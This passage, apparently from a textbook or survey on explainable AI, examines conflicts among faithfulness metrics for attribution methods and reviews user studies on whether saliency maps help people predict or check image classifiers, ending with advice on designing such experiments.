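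PGI's results depended heavily on its settings. On spam-email data, with one way of disturbing the features, random numbers ranked above Integrated Gradients with a median baseline. The best baseline also changed with the number of top features disturbed. One scored best for up to 11 features, another for 12 to 41, and a third for more than 41. The distance score rewards agreement, so it can favour methods that share an error.

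Later comparisons have found the same pattern:

- *DocXEval* (2026), which covers models that read documents, found correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between one faithfulness score and several others. Two more scores had no correlation with the rest.
- *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a predictor out of each explanation and tests it on new data. Across all its experiments, this score had a correlation of only 0.12 with infidelity, an older score that checks whether attributions predict changes in output. Within single experiments, where someone would actually choose a method, the average was 0.43.
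- *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a benchmark of 17 methods and 20 scores in 7,560 combinations, in which conflicts between scores made the rankings unreliable.
- *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a 2024 post about language models, lists six ways in which researchers vary the procedure for switching off parts of a model. In three case studies, the faithfulness of a proposed circuit, the set of parts said to perform a task, depended heavily on such details.

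Some of these conflicts come from noisy or badly designed scores, as Barr and colleagues' shuffling experiment shows. Others arise because the scores measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common scores can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from the others. Two of the three are sufficiency, which keeps only the features the explanation names and checks that the output is preserved, and comprehensiveness, which removes those features and checks that the output falls.

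An alarm with three sensors shows how this happens. Its volume is $0.8\max(A, B) + 0.2C$, and all three sensors read 1.

| Explanation | Volume with only that sensor | Volume without that sensor |
|---|---|---|
| "Because of A" | 0.8 | 1 |
| "Because of C" | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A scores highest on sufficiency because it can produce most of the volume alone. C scores highest on comprehensiveness because B makes up for the loss of A, but nothing makes up for the loss of C. Both scores are correct, and more precise measurement would not make them agree. Averaging them would hide what each one measures.

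Overall rankings of attribution methods mean very little. Dembinsky and colleagues sort the published measures for scoring explanations into 41 groups, so the inventor of a new method has many chances to find one on which it wins. A result such as "Grad-CAM beats SHAP on deletion, with blurred replacements, for this network" is narrower but can be checked. The scores of a random map and an edge detector should be reported with it, because a test that can't separate a method from those two provides no evidence of the method's faithfulness.

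Shanklin and colleagues argue that the intended use of an explanation should determine how it is scored. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by their Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues showed that this amounts to adopting a particular faithfulness score, and that the purpose of the notice justifies some of the choices behind that score but not others. A bank defending such a notice would have to justify the others separately, because a high score isn't evidence that the score was well chosen.

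## Testing whether people learn about the model from the picture

Deletion and randomisation tests compare a picture with a model without involving a human reader, so they can't show whether anyone learns from the picture. User studies can, but only if they measure what people learn. Most measure how much people like an explanation, how far they trust the model after seeing it, how well they predict its output on new inputs, or how often they notice the model's errors.

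Ratings of how much people like or trust an explanation are the easiest to collect. In *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025), 21 volunteers rated the quality and helpfulness of texts that a language model had written about a classifier's channels. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated statements such as "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." Such questions have no wrong answers, so a participant can honestly give top marks to a map that does not depend on the model.

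Asking people to predict a model's output or report its errors can show whether they understand it, because their answers can be wrong. Someone who has grasped the model's rule can apply it to a new photograph, and someone who knows what the model relied on may notice when it relied on the wrong thing. Such a study also needs a comparison group that doesn't see the picture, because a birdwatcher can reject a wrong bird label without a heatmap.

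A faithful map can fail both tests. Suppose a classifier separates kit foxes from red foxes by the size of their ears. An accurate map highlights the ears in every photograph but doesn't show that large ears mean "kit fox", so a reader who has studied fifty such maps may still have to guess how the classifier will label the next fox. The map highlights the ears whether the classifier is correct or mistakes a red fox for a kit fox.

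### Predicting the model's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested how well 1,150 people recruited online could predict a model's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then guessed its answers for seven new images without seeing any maps. If the maps had been visible during the guessing, a map that merely encoded the answer in its colours would have earned a perfect score.

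One group never saw maps. Another saw "control" maps from a program that marks whatever is eye-catching in an image and never consults the classifier. The remaining groups, of about 30 people each, saw maps from one attribution method. The researchers repeated the experiment with three classifiers, all using network designs from the mid-2010s:

- one that told huskies from wolves by the background
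- one that told apart two plant families by their leaves, a task that lay people would find very hard
- one that often confused kit foxes with red foxes

In the husky and fox tasks, half of the model's answers were wrong, so participants who named the animal correctly would match the model only half the time. The table gives the percentage of the model's answers that participants predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds. A dagger marks a significant gain over seeing no map.

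| Map shown during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Control | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 † | 60.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 † | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 † | 85.0 † | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 † | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 † | 82.6 | 53.7 |

The 21-point gain with Grad-CAM is strong evidence that people can learn from a heatmap how a model behaves. The task was favourable, though, because snow or grass fills much of the picture and even a coarse heatmap can highlight it. Gains were smaller on the leaf task, where the plain gradient was among the best methods, and no method helped on the fox task.

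Colin and colleagues infer from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. This inference is shaky, because on the leaves, participants who saw the control maps made slightly better predictions than those who saw no explanation.

Faithfulness did not explain the pattern, since methods with good deletion scores were often among the less useful ones. Colin and colleagues found a better match in how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more alike the regions were, the less the maps helped, which fits the example of the foxes' ears. Their explanation is that attribution maps show which regions influence the model's output but not which features of those regions matter. I consider this a good hypothesis but not yet a likely one, because the evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differ in their networks and cues.

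### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) mainly examined error detection, with 950 participants in 19 studies of 50 people each. It compared Grad-CAM with three classifiers designed to be interpretable. BagNet scores small regions of the image and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows the calculation itself. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with prototypes, which are patches from training images. Most tests used photographs of birds without species names, so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

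In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. The last column below shows the rate at which they accepted correct predictions minus the rate at which they accepted incorrect ones. This difference would be zero for someone who was guessing.

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
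| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

People accepted about 60 per cent of the wrong predictions, and Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations encourage trust even in errors. But the researchers did not include a comparison group without explanations because, with the names hidden, its members would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The study therefore can't show how much of the misplaced trust came from the pictures and how much from a general tendency to believe computers.

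The other task showed four candidate classes with their explanations and asked which was correct, so guessing would give 25 per cent. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants chose correctly 71.2 per cent of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4 per cent when it was wrong. When asked instead which class the model had chosen, they answered correctly 53.6 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The maps helped them identify the model's output, but not judge whether it was correct.

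BagNet's heatmaps are faithful to the model, but participants often could not use them to identify its choice. They only had to find the heatmap with the most red and least blue, but they succeeded for just 50.4 per cent of the model's correct bird predictions and 30.0 per cent of its incorrect ones, apparently because the maps for the leading classes looked so similar.

Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. They rated their own understanding lower after seeing their scores.

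*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants in HIVE had to give fine-grained ratings of vague ideas and were not shown the activation values that prototype models use. Kim and colleagues had simplified the prototype models' explanations after people in pilot studies found them overwhelming. The results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree therefore apply to simpler explanations than a real user would see.

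### Heatmaps against similar photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included the comparison groups that HIVE lacked. They showed 320 lay people a photograph with the label and confidence given by the classifier ResNet-34, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants saw only this information, while others also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training photographs with the same label. One of the heatmaps came from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier. A third of the photographs contained small alterations designed to fool the classifier.

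| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation, which finds the pixels that best support the label | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar photographs helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM or the heatmap that ignored the classifier. On dog breeds, however, people were significantly less accurate with similar photographs or Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence score alone.

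These averages come from a deliberately difficult mix of images. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for unaltered photographs. On ImageNet, a program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw the confidence were right 84.8 per cent of the time, and those with heatmaps up to 88.8 per cent. This is a real benefit, but people were also much more accurate than the program when they used a heatmap that did not depend on the classifier. The heatmaps may have helped people examine the photograph without teaching them anything about the model.

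For ordinary dog photographs, only the group shown similar photographs was more accurate than the program, at 82.9 per cent compared with 81.1 per cent. For altered photographs, adding any explanation tended to make people accept the wrong label. The comparison group saw the same labels and confidence scores without an explanation, so this is better evidence than HIVE's that pictures can increase belief in errors.

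Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The six who were shown similar photographs were right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 68.0 per cent for the five who were shown Grad-CAM. Even if every answer were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

Before the main study, Nguyen and colleagues dropped the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP because their maps looked too noisy to be useful. Yet the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients were among the three methods that significantly helped people predict the leaf classifier's output. People may learn something from a method in one task even if it looks unhelpful in another.

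### Studies with clinicians

Clinical studies show a similar gap between ratings and accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 97 participants from several specialties rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust. In another, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed correctly 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a SmoothGrad map, so nearly all the benefit came from the prediction. Of the decisions that changed because of an explanation, 31 per cent changed for the worse.

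*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Experts in the study saw the named features that a model had detected and could correct them. Their accuracy was 75 per cent without saliency maps and 81.7 per cent with them. The sample was too small to establish that the maps helped. A one-sided test for improvement gave a p-value of 0.09, and a two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would have given about 0.18.

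People defer strongly to a model's answer, and a heatmap has to overcome this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers' accuracy was 79.7 per cent when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The experiment compared only right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show whether a heatmap would reduce or increase this deference.

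Saliency maps may also contain little useful information for clinicians to find. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used a program instead of a human reader to measure how much each map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest, much as a doctor might judge whether the model had used the right area. They tested two networks on 303,768 decisions each, from the hospital that supplied the training data and two outside sites.

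Adding this measure to the model's confidence never improved error detection by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one network, focused maps were associated with correct answers at one hospital and with errors at another. A doctor who had learned to trust focused maps at the first hospital would have done worse at the second. This result counts against the most obvious way to use the maps, though their other features might still be informative.

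### Predicting what activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues showed people nine images that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and nine that activated it weakly. Participants then predicted which of two new photographs would activate the channel more.

In the first experiment, with ten people, accuracy was 82 per cent with synthetic images and 92 per cent with real photographs. With no examples, it was close to the chance level of 50 per cent. In a second experiment, with 23 people, accuracy was 72 per cent with synthetic images and 91 per cent with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that researchers had picked as especially interpretable were only slightly easier.

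Testing people on photographs may have favored real photographs over synthetic images as explanations. The comparison is still relevant because people usually want to know how a network handles photographs, and synthetic images are of little use for that if they help less than a list of examples. People still did much better with synthetic images than with nothing.

That margin shrank in a harder task. Supporters of feature visualisation say that it isolates what causes a unit to respond, whereas a photograph of a dog's eye usually includes the rest of the dog. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They showed participants two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy activated the unit more. Accuracy was 68 per cent with synthetic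 images, 66 to 67 per cent with the other kinds of example, including real photographs, and 60 per cent with no examples.

Comparing people's scores with chance can be misleading. People shown synthetic images scored 18 points above chance but only 8 points above the group without examples, who could work out some answers from the photographs alone, perhaps by assuming that the main object mattered.

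Newer networks were no easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the two-photograph test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. With real photographs as examples, people scored about 80 per cent for every network, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

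Even this score overstates how well people understood the units, because the test photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme photographs for two of the networks, accuracy dropped sharply with real examples and fell almost to chance with synthetic images. Knowing what activates a unit most did little to help people predict its response to less extreme photographs, as one would expect from the theory of Geirhos and colleagues.

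*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of six vision foundation models, concludes that more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret. Models whose features responded to a few neighbouring pixels tended to be easier for people to interpret, but with only six models, this link was statistically significant for just one of the three measures of interpretability.

### Designing an adequate experiment

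An adequate experiment starts with a stated task and a model whose behaviour the researchers know. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier trained on images in which one class had a marker planted in the corner. The classifier scored 98 per cent on marked test images and 63 per cent on clean ones, which confirmed that it relied on the marker. Even on clean images, its Grad-CAM map peaked in the empty corner 92 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the saliency map. A user study could test whether people notice the highlighted corner and work out what it means.

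The made-up classifier that answers "cow" whenever the lower half of an image is green would serve as well. Participants study photographs with the model's answers, then predict its answers for equal numbers of cows and horses on grass and on sand. Those who go by the animal will be right half the time, and those who have discovered the rule will always be right. Different groups see different pictures while they study:

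| Group sees | If the real map does no better |
|---|---|
| No picture | The map taught people nothing extra |
| A random map, such as one from a scrambled network | Any coloured overlay would have done |
| Real photographs that received the same answer | Plain examples would have done |

Studies should show the real map to several groups, each with different colours, scales or thresholds, because these choices affect which maps people accept. Interactive displays should be tested in the same way. Panigrahi and colleagues didn't test their advice about default views, since no participant compared one default with another. But they observed that participants who could edit a bird's features usually changed one at a time and then changed it back, as a careful experimenter would.

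The main outcome should be accuracy, reported separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. Ratings can't replace it, nor can preferences like those of the practitioners who chose between conflicting explanations. For clinical tools, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's decision before and after seeing the AI result, and counting both corrections and changes from right to wrong. If there are ten of each, average accuracy stays the same.

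The groups also have to be large enough. To detect a rise in accuracy from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80 per cent probability at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

independent answers. For a rise from 60 to 68 per cent, that is about 560 answers, or 28 people who answer 20 questions each. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the real number is higher. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, it would be about 81 people.

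Researchers should repeat the experiment with diffuse cues such as texture, and with the people who would use the explanations at work. Cost is a weak reason not to, since Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a Grad-CAM study with 50 participants. They say the greater obstacles are the time and expertise needed to design a good task.
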